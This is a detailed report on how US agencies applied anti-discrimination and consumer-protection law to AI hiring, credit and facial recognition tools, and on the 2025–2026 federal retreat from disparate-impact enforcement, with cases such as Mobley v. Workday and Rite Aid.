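Homeland Security's entry mostly covers the department's own conduct, not that of the companies it polices. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC signed neither statement, although they had asked the public in 2021 how banks' use of AI affected fair lending.

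### What the statements could do

Both statements end with a note that they create no rights or obligations, are not enforceable and are not final agency action. Courts generally review only final agency action, so a company that disagreed with either statement had nothing to challenge until an agency brought a case.

The statements could still warn companies. WilmerHale advised clients to list their automated systems, rate the risk of each, document their design and testing, and control changes to them. Banks would recognize these steps from the 2011 model risk guidance. The warning evidently reached companies' lawyers, but this doesn't show how many clients followed the advice.

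The 2023 statement did less to align the agencies' readings of the law. The signatories agreed that using technology does not excuse breaking the law, but they did not agree on a common test for discrimination. The EEOC applies a test for unequal effects, or "disparate impact," that Congress wrote into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law. The FTC had warned that tools with discriminatory effects may violate its general ban on unfair practices, a much more contested reading. The 2023 statement does not use the term "disparate impact."

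The agency heads also committed themselves in public. CFPB's *Automated Systems and Advanced Technology Not an Excuse for Lawbreaking Behavior*, the press release that accompanied the 2023 statement, quotes Khan as saying, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Chopra and Clarke both promised to work with the other agencies. But the joint statement named no lead agency and set no timetable or procedure for passing on complaints. By contrast, after their first agreement failed, the agencies that shared responsibility for power-line permits included lead agencies and timelines in their second.

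The 2024 list is a fair place to look for joint work because the agencies had good reason to advertise it. It mentions a meeting of federal civil rights officials, which a presidential order had required, and a children's privacy case that the FTC and the Justice Department brought against Amazon in May 2023. The FTC routinely relies on the Justice Department in cases that seek civil penalties, so the joint statement probably had little to do with the Amazon case. The home valuation rule was also a joint project, but Congress had ordered it, and the CFPB's partners were financial regulators that did not sign the joint statement.

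The list includes no discrimination case that two signatories brought together, no referral from one to another and no sharing of staff. It may omit some cooperation, because it is only a selection and investigations are usually confidential.

### Hiring software under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another without good reason. The employer in that case had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

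Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, as described in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises executive agencies on the law:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
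3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Federal agencies were coordinating on hiring discrimination decades before the joint statements. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how employers should validate tests and other hiring methods. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths" rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

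In May 2023, about three weeks after the first joint statement, the EEOC explained how these principles apply to algorithms. Its document covered résumé scanners, chatbots, employee monitoring software, and tests or games that use AI, according to Law360. The EEOC also warned that an employer may be liable for a vendor's tool, even if the vendor wrongly assured the employer that the tool had no adverse impact.

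If 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs and the software advances 180 men and 84 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 80%. If only 20 men and 10 women apply and the software advances six men and two women, the ratio is 67%, but advancing one more woman would make the rates equal. The EEOC therefore called the four-fifths test a rule of thumb and noted that statistical tests may be more appropriate in some cases.

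In its best-known case on hiring software, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup in 2022 for programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company, which hired online tutors, settled in August 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing. The case supports the agencies' claim that existing laws apply to software, since the EEOC brought it under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. But an explicit age limit is intentional discrimination whether a person or a computer applies it. The settlement did not resolve how the law treats a system that learned its own criteria, or who is liable for a system that another company built.

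### Mobley v. Workday

A private suit is testing both questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that ran on Workday's human resources software, and never got past screening. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its tools had a disparate impact based on race, age and disability.

Federal employment laws mainly bind employers, employment agencies and unions, but they define an employer to include its agents. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing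 applicants. By this reasoning, a spreadsheet maker would probably not be an agent of an employer that used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria.

The July 2024 ruling only allowed Mobley's suit to proceed. In April 2024, the month of the second joint statement, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting his legal theories. The brief may be the clearest example of a signatory acting on the pledge.

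On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claims, which let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard a low bar. Workday had disclosed that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the rejections involved an AI recommendation.

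In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that two federal appeals courts had agreed with this reading. The California district court had rejected that reading in 2017, but Workday argued that the 2017 decision no longer held after Loper Bright, the 2024 ruling on deference to agencies. In March, Judge Lin refused to dismiss the age claims. Bussing cautioned in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order decided little, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

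After Loper Bright, agencies can no longer expect courts to defer to their reading of a statute, even when several of them agree on it in a joint statement.

In June the judge limited the claims under California law. She held that the law did not cover Workday's screening of applicants outside California for jobs outside the state, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs were seeking class certification in September. Unlike a collective action, which applicants have to opt in to, a class can include people who have taken no steps to join.

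Workday replied on November 10, 2026 with an opposition to class certification and a motion to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It argues that the case involves three different features, built by two companies using different data, and that each employer chooses whether to turn them on. It says a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

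The evidence about effects is limited so far. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison helps Workday less than it may seem, since most applications fail with or without AI. To detect an effect, the plaintiffs would have to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants, which requires the missing data. This makes it hard to take the law's first step, proving that a particular practice caused the disparity, even with access to the vendor's records. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

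### Executive Order 14110 and its reversal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden gave the agencies' work on AI a formal mandate with Executive Order 14110. He told the Justice Department to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices, and he told the Labor Department to write guidance on hiring algorithms for federal contractors. He only encouraged the CFPB and FHFA to have lenders and others check their underwriting and home valuation models for bias, because presidents then generally avoided giving direct orders to independent regulators. The order also addressed other risks, and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government.

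President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and suspend anything inconsistent with a new policy of American AI dominance. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists the guidance that disappeared from agency websites, including the EEOC's documents on disability and Title VII and the Labor Department's guidance for contractors.

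The two EEOC documents date from May 2022 and May 2023, before Biden's order, so the instruction to review work done under that order does not explain their removal. The EEOC's new acting chair, Andrea Lucas, did not need an instruction to remove them, because they were nonbinding technical assistance. In March 2026, National Law Review found that the EEOC's AI page, which had held the joint enforcement statements, was still missing.

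The EEOC then withdrew from all disparate impact cases, following Trump's April 2025 order against that theory. In September 2025 it planned to close all pending disparate impact charges and was expected to give the complainants letters allowing them to sue, according to Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*. It also cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, whom Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes as critical to developing such claims.

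On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. The office reasoned that liability for unequal outcomes, without regard to likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. It proposed to read Title VII more narrowly, so that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under that standard, a vendor's ranking software would be easy to defend if it had some plausible connection to the job.

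The opinion neither changes the statute nor binds courts. It binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding its guidelines on how to validate hiring methods, but according to the law firm Ogletree, the agenda entry specifies that this would not affect the other agencies' use of them. The guidelines, which four agencies adopted together, would then remain in force at some of them but not at the EEOC, the agency most concerned with them.

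By December 2026, the older and more formal instruments had lasted best.

| Instrument | Adopted by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact provision of Title VII | Congress, 1991 | In force |
| Uniform Guidelines | Four agencies, 1978 | In force; the EEOC sent its rescission to the White House for review in the fall of 2026 |
| Enforcement plan naming AI as a priority | EEOC, for 2024–2028 | Replaced on June 4, 2026 |
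| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden, 2023 | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| Guidance on hiring software | EEOC, 2022 and 2023 | Removed in early 2025 |
| Joint statement of 2023 | Four agencies | Still on the FTC's website; the EEOC has removed its page |
| Joint statement of 2024 | Nine agencies | Gone from the EEOC's AI page; the ACLU of Massachusetts keeps a copy |

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported the White House review, and no final rule appears to have followed. The joint statements had never bound anyone, so they could lose their effect without any agency repealing them.

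### Was existing law enough?

The agencies argued in their defense that they could act before Congress passed an AI law. WilmerHale took the statement as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon, leaving existing law as the only option for now. Much of what followed supports the agencies' argument. The age discrimination law was enough for the iTutorGroup settlement, and Mobley's suit rests on statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990. Those statutes did not depend on the pledge, so his case continued after the EEOC took down its guidance.

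Critics can reply that the pledge was about enforcement, which depended on who was in office. By spring 2025, none of the four people who signed the first statement still held the job. The EEOC's new enforcement plan commits the agency to following the President's order against disparate impact, as HR Dive reported, and treats intentional discrimination as inherently worse than disparate impact. Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026) lists the chair's priorities, which include discrimination arising from diversity programs and bias against American workers.

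Private suits can replace only part of agency enforcement, because applicants rarely know that software ranked them, and a suit over a statistical pattern needs experts and access to company records. The EEOC and state agencies can investigate without waiting for an applicant to find a lawyer. California's rules now extend liability to vendors that act as employers' agents. Texas's AI law requires proof of intent, so the same ranking software could be unlawful in California and lawful in Texas.

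A new statute would not necessarily have done better. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but according to National Law Review, the city received only two complaints in two years. State auditors checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

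## Credit algorithms under the 1974 lending discrimination law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit, an explanation that people rejected by hiring software seldom get. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, along with the requirement to give reasons. The act covers mortgages, credit cards, car loans, student loans and business loans, whatever the lender's charter.

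The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the CFPB took over most of them in 2011. Until July 2026, Regulation B required a lender using a credit algorithm to say why it had refused someone, and the lender could be liable if the algorithm refused one group more often than another without good reason. The CFPB's version still requires lenders to give reasons but no longer includes that liability.

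### The adverse action notice

A lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms generally must send the customer an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or explains how to get them. The lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under Regulation B, it cannot simply say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or failed to meet internal standards. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that the lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit, such as the age of the car that the loan would pay for.

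The notice lets applicants correct a mistake in their credit file or work on a weakness, and it may alert them to discrimination. But a lender that uses a machine learning model may not know which of several hundred inputs led to a refusal. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB told other enforcers that it read the law as still requiring such a lender to give specific reasons, with no exception for complex or opaque models.

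In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest box on its sample form's checklist of common reasons if that box did not describe the real reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of what she bought, for example, would probably have to describe the purchases in more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

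The withdrawal did not create an exception for complex models, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change the section on notices. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which trains consumer lawyers, points out in its *Consumer Financial Protection Act* that the CFPB did not question the documents' analysis or conclusions. A separate NCLC article (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders have gained some room to argue that a broad reason such as "purchasing history" is specific enough.

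### Drawing reasons from a model

Lenders can fairly easily find the reasons for a denial with a traditional scorecard, which adds up an applicant's points for each factor. The commentary to Regulation B lets them compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who narrowly passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who narrowly passed |
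|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | 52 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 25 | 24 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Total | 105 | 140 | 155 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant lost the most points for her card use (15) and recent applications (10). Compared with those who narrowly passed, she lost the most for her short credit history (22) and card use (18). If the lender lists only two reasons, it would include her credit history only under the second comparison.

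In a machine learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so no factor has a fixed number of points. Lenders therefore use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates a 4% risk of default for a typical applicant and 15% for an applicant who differs in two ways, heavy card use and a short credit history. Changing only the typical applicant's card use raises the estimate to 6%, and changing only the credit history raises it to 5%.

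Card use therefore adds 2 points of risk if the analyst changes it first and 10 if the analyst changes it second, an average of 6. Credit history adds 1 point or 9, an average of 5. Together the averages account for the full 11-point difference between 4% and 15%. Card use is the main reason, but its average of 6 understates what the applicant could gain by acting on it, because paying off her cards would lower the estimate by 10 points, from 15% to 5%.

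Thirty factors produce more than a billion combinations to test, so software commonly estimates the values from a sample or takes shortcuts. Two runs can then rank factors with similar values differently. The result also depends on whom the analyst treats as typical, just as the scorecard's reasons depended on the comparison group.

Overlapping inputs can make the reasons for a refusal less stable. Total card debt and the share of card limits in use carry much of the same information, so a model retrained on slightly newer data may rely more on one and less on the other without becoming more accurate. An applicant refused in March and again in April could receive different reasons even though nothing about her had changed.

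The 2022 circular warned that these methods only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation. This is hard because nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare it with. A lender can reduce the problem by grouping overlapping inputs, or by constraining the model so that, for example, another missed payment never lowers the estimated risk. It can also use a simpler model and accept any loss of accuracy.

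### The effects test in numbers

A truthful notice explains one decision to one applicant, but it does not show whether a model refuses some groups far more often than others. Regulation B addressed such disparities through the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, which the Federal Reserve added in 1977. The test had three steps, much like those under Title VII. Once there was evidence of an unequal effect, the lender could defend the practice as meeting a legitimate business need, but the practice was still unlawful if another with less unequal effects could reasonably meet that need just as well.

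Unequal effects are hard to measure in lending because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Analysts estimate an applicant's race from surname and address, which is called proxy analysis. They often calculate an adverse impact ratio, which compares approval rates between groups, much as the four-fifths rule compares selection rates in hiring. No lending statute sets a passing ratio, though many analysts use the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold.

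Suppose 8,000 white and 2,000 Black people apply for a credit card. The lender currently uses model A, and its analysts have built two alternatives. The lender earns $300 from each approved customer who repays and loses $5,000 on each default.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Expected defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,800 (60%) | 840 (42%) | 0.70 | 169 | $796,300 |
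| B | 4,720 (59%) | 1,000 (50%) | 0.85 | 177 | $777,900 |
| C | 4,400 (55%) | 1,040 (52%) | 0.95 | 218 | $476,600 |

Model C would probably fail as an alternative because it costs the lender 40% of its profit. Model B is harder to judge because it approves 160 more Black applicants and costs about 2% of the profit, which may be less than the error in the forecast. Regulation B did not specify how much worse an alternative could perform and still meet the need "as well", so lenders and examiners had to argue about cases like this one.

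Analysts can find a model like B by removing or reshaping one input at a time, or by training hundreds of versions and plotting each one's accuracy against its ratio. Machine learning makes this search easy, because many versions of a model can be about equally accurate but approve different people. Analysts use the estimates of race to help choose among versions, but the estimates are not an input to the score, so B applies the same formula to every applicant.

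### Withdrawal in step

In 1994 ten federal agencies, including the Justice Department, HUD, the FTC and the bank regulators, issued a joint policy statement describing disparate impact as a way to prove lending discrimination. Starting in April 2025, they abandoned the theory in quick succession.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 23, 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14281 against disparate impact liability |
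| July 2025 | OCC | Told examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact and cut it from their fair lending handbook |
| January 2026 | HUD | Proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the question to courts |
| February 2026 | FHFA | Repealed its fair lending rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| April 22, 2026 | CFPB | Published amendments removing the effects test from Regulation B |
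| June 12, 2026 | Justice Department | Advised the FTC that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination |
| August 25, 2026 | Seven agencies | Rescinded a 2022 joint statement on special purpose credit programs |

The executive order made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It also told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include such liability, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) reported. An order cannot amend a statute, so each agency had to change its own rules or examination materials. The OCC could change its examiners' instructions at once, while the CFPB had to go through notice and comment to revise its rule. The FDIC removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes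 the CFPB's rule as part of this series of cuts to fair lending supervision and enforcement.

The CFPB proposed its rule in November 2025, allowed 30 days for comment over Thanksgiving, and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule as proposed. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau had "consulted or offered to consult" with other agencies, and it answered the policy objections by saying that policy cannot override the law.

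Regulation B now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has discriminated. The new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic.

The intent requirement matters a great deal for machine learning. A manager who picks postal codes in order to exclude Black applicants still breaks the law. But if an algorithm finds on its own that some combination of shopping habits and phone type predicts default, and that combination also tracks race, nobody intended the result. The CFPB kept the commentary's older statement that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination. It deleted the companion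 sentence, which warned that neutral factors in such systems could still fail the effects test.

The amendments did not cover every lender, because the Federal Reserve still writes the ECOA rules for most car dealers. Commenters asked the CFPB to coordinate with the Federal Reserve, and the CFPB replied only that it was available for consultation.

### The joint statement on special purpose credit programs

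ECOA lets lenders run special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to a group that would otherwise have trouble getting it. A bank might use one to reach people it rejects under its ordinary model because they have little credit history. In February 2022, eight agencies issued a joint statement encouraging such programs. At that time, Regulation B let a program limit eligibility by race or sex under certain conditions.

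The April 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex in special purpose credit programs. If a program uses another protected characteristic, such as age, the lender needs evidence for each participant that, without the program, that characteristic would keep them from getting the credit. Few lenders are likely to collect that evidence. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs.

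Seven of the eight agencies then withdrew the joint statement in FDIC, NCUA, OCC, CFPB, HUD, DOJ and FHFA's *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). HUD had already withdrawn two supporting documents in September 2025, and the CFPB had amended the regulation in April 2026 and withdrawn its own advisory opinion in June. By August the statement described a rule that no longer existed, and the agencies gave this as a reason for rescinding it.

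The Federal Reserve, the eighth agency, withdrew its version separately, which Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Jointly Rescind 2022 Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) called curious, but the outcome for lenders was the same. The rescission needed no public comment, so it was much quicker than the CFPB's change to the regulation it relied on.

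### What the words of the act allow

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic. It does not mention effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers them. Both sides argue mainly from Inclusive Communities, the 2015 case in which the Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Court considered whether a statute's wording covers the results of an action as well as the intent behind it, and whether allowing such claims fits the statute's purpose.

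The Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to refuse someone a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The Supreme Court treated that phrase as central because a home can become unavailable without anyone intending it. ECOA has no such phrase. The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) argues that a lender must be aware of a trait to discriminate on the basis of it. A lender that ignores race would have made the same decision about an applicant of another race.

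Consumer groups respond by citing a different section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and other real estate transactions. That section forbids businesses to discriminate "because of" race and does not mention effects, but the Court held that it too allows disparate impact claims. NCRC, a coalition of community lending groups, argues that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" suggests effects even more strongly than "because of".

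The consumer groups' best precedent is the Court's ruling that the home loan section covers effects. The CFPB replied that this section is close to wording about effects and includes an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered. ECOA has no comparable wording or exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the agencies had to infer much of it, since the Court said little about the reasons for its ruling.

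They also point to ECOA's clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argue that this would be unnecessary if every violation were intentional. The CFPB answered that intentional conduct comes in degrees and can include recklessness. It could have answered more simply that lenders can also break the act by accident, for example by failing to send an adverse action notice.

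The act's legislative history favors the consumer groups. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments says that courts and agencies may "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and should use the employment cases as guides. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the report little weight because it came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination. But according to the CFPB's own account of the law, Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976 and added race then, so for race claims the report came from the Congress that created the protection. This will not persuade judges who give weight only to enacted text, and there are now more of them.

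Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB counted two federal appeals courts that had found disparate impact liability with little analysis, and two that had assumed it without deciding. Seven weeks later, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that no appeals court had squarely held that ECOA allows such claims. In its view, one of the first two courts had only assumed the point, and the other's ruling was about something else.

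The office had also advised the CFPB in 2018 that the opposite reading was reasonable. The office explains the change by noting that a reasonable reading was enough before Loper Bright, whereas now the question is which reading is best. This also means that the older reading was not plainly wrong.

### Algorithms in the policy argument

Many commenters told the CFPB that disparate impact is especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that the law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and lenders and make it harder to use AI to expand credit. It added that if the statute does not cover unintended effects, that was Congress's choice.

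The CFPB also objected that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to balance approvals by race, a constitutional argument the Justice Department later made about hiring. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact in other statutes, and that credit, unlike college admission, is not a contest for a fixed number of places. The invented models show why people disagree. The analysts deliberately consider race when they choose B over A, but B applies the same formula to every applicant. Lowering the passing score only for Black applicants would be intentional discrimination under either side's reading.

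Some supporters of the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still use proxy analysis to test themselves. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had no authority over the other laws involved.

### The lawsuit

Two fair lending groups and two companies that test credit models sued the CFPB on May 27, 2026, asking a federal court in Washington to set aside its final rule on Regulation B (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). They argue that the CFPB misread the statute, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the acting director got his post, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

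The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, expect to lose business. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. That somewhat overstates the old law, because Regulation B did not explicitly require such tests. Lenders ran them to avoid liability. The home valuation rule still requires controls against discrimination in the models it covers.

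The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The two sides agreed to have Judge Beryl Howell decide the case on written motions, with the last brief due on January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court, and says the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

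Borrowers can still sue lenders under ECOA, and judges can reject the CFPB's new reading. But the act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that relied on the rule after July 21 could therefore have a defense against disparate impact claims whatever Judge Howell decides. That defense doesn't cover earlier lending decisions, and the act gives borrowers five years to sue.

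The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, because HUD's proposal cannot undo the Supreme Court's decision. No comparable ruling protects people who apply for credit cards, student loans or most car loans.

### States that still enforce

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used an AI model to evaluate applicants. She alleged that one of the model's inputs was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former borrowers who default on their federal loans. Two graduates with the same income and credit record could therefore get different results because they attended different colleges. According to Campbell, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects.

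She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and that some of its adverse action notices did not give the real reasons. The settlement required the company to set up controls and fair lending tests for its models.

Campbell relied on the state's consumer protection law as well as ECOA, so the federal rollback does not remove the whole basis for a similar case. But the settlement resolved the allegations without a trial, so it did not establish how a court would apply Massachusetts law to a credit model. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency gave lenders more explicit notice by adopting regulations on disparate impact under the state's discrimination law, which covers lending.

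Commenters on both sides of the CFPB's rulemaking expected state law to limit the effect of the federal change. One anonymous commenter predicted that banks would keep their fair lending programs largely unchanged, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. Consumer advocates warned that lenders would face conflicting standards. A lender that uses one model nationwide has a good reason to keep testing it for unequal effects, but it can no longer count on the CFPB to approve of how it uses the results.

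## The Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", whether a company relies on a machine learning model, a printed leaflet or a door-to-door salesman. The lending discrimination law, by contrast, applies to an algorithm only when a lender uses it to make credit decisions. Congress added the ban on unfair and deceptive practices in 1938 and left the FTC and the courts to work out what it covers.

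The FTC cannot enforce section 5 against banks, federal credit unions, airlines or most nonprofit organizations, though bank regulators apply it to banks. The FTC can still enforce it against companies that sell software to those institutions.

Section 5 is written in general terms and doesn't specify how accurate a model must be or how a company should test it. Companies have to infer these requirements from the FTC's cases, in which the agency applies one test for deception and another for unfairness.

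A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) summarizes the test. "Material" means likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The test is easiest to apply when a company makes a claim that can be checked. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when tests on general text had found 53%, little better than chance. Accuracy was the main reason to buy the tool, so the claim was material. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC, lists this case alongside those against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer"; IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software; and Evolv, which sold weapons scanners.

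A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. Under a test that Congress wrote into the act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

### Rite Aid's cameras

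From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared customers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of images and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a likely match. For most people in the database, employees had instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

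The FTC (2023) sued Rite Aid on December 19, 2023, alleging that the company unfairly used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches. The agency did not argue that facial recognition is unfair in itself.

| What Rite Aid allegedly failed to do | Evidence the FTC cited |
|---|---|
| Consider the risks to customers | An internal presentation listed only one risk, about media attention and customer acceptance |
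| Test accuracy before using the software | It obtained no test results from either vendor, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed accuracy |
| Keep poor images out of the database | Staff enrolled blurry or badly lit pictures, one of which caused dozens of false alerts in a day |
| Train and oversee employees | Training took an hour or two, rarely left a record, and barely mentioned false matches |
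| Monitor accuracy afterwards | Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 |

The large database probably added to the false alerts. If the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons, and a store compares each visitor with 20,000 images, each visitor has about a 2% chance of a false match. At that rate, 10,000 visitors produce roughly 200 false alerts. Even if 20 people in the database also come in and the software recognizes them all, about ten out of eleven alerts are wrong. With only 200 images from nearby stores, the same software would produce about two false alerts.

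These figures are invented, but Rite Aid's records show a similar problem. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". One image generated more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the country. Another, which employees in the Bronx had added, generated more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

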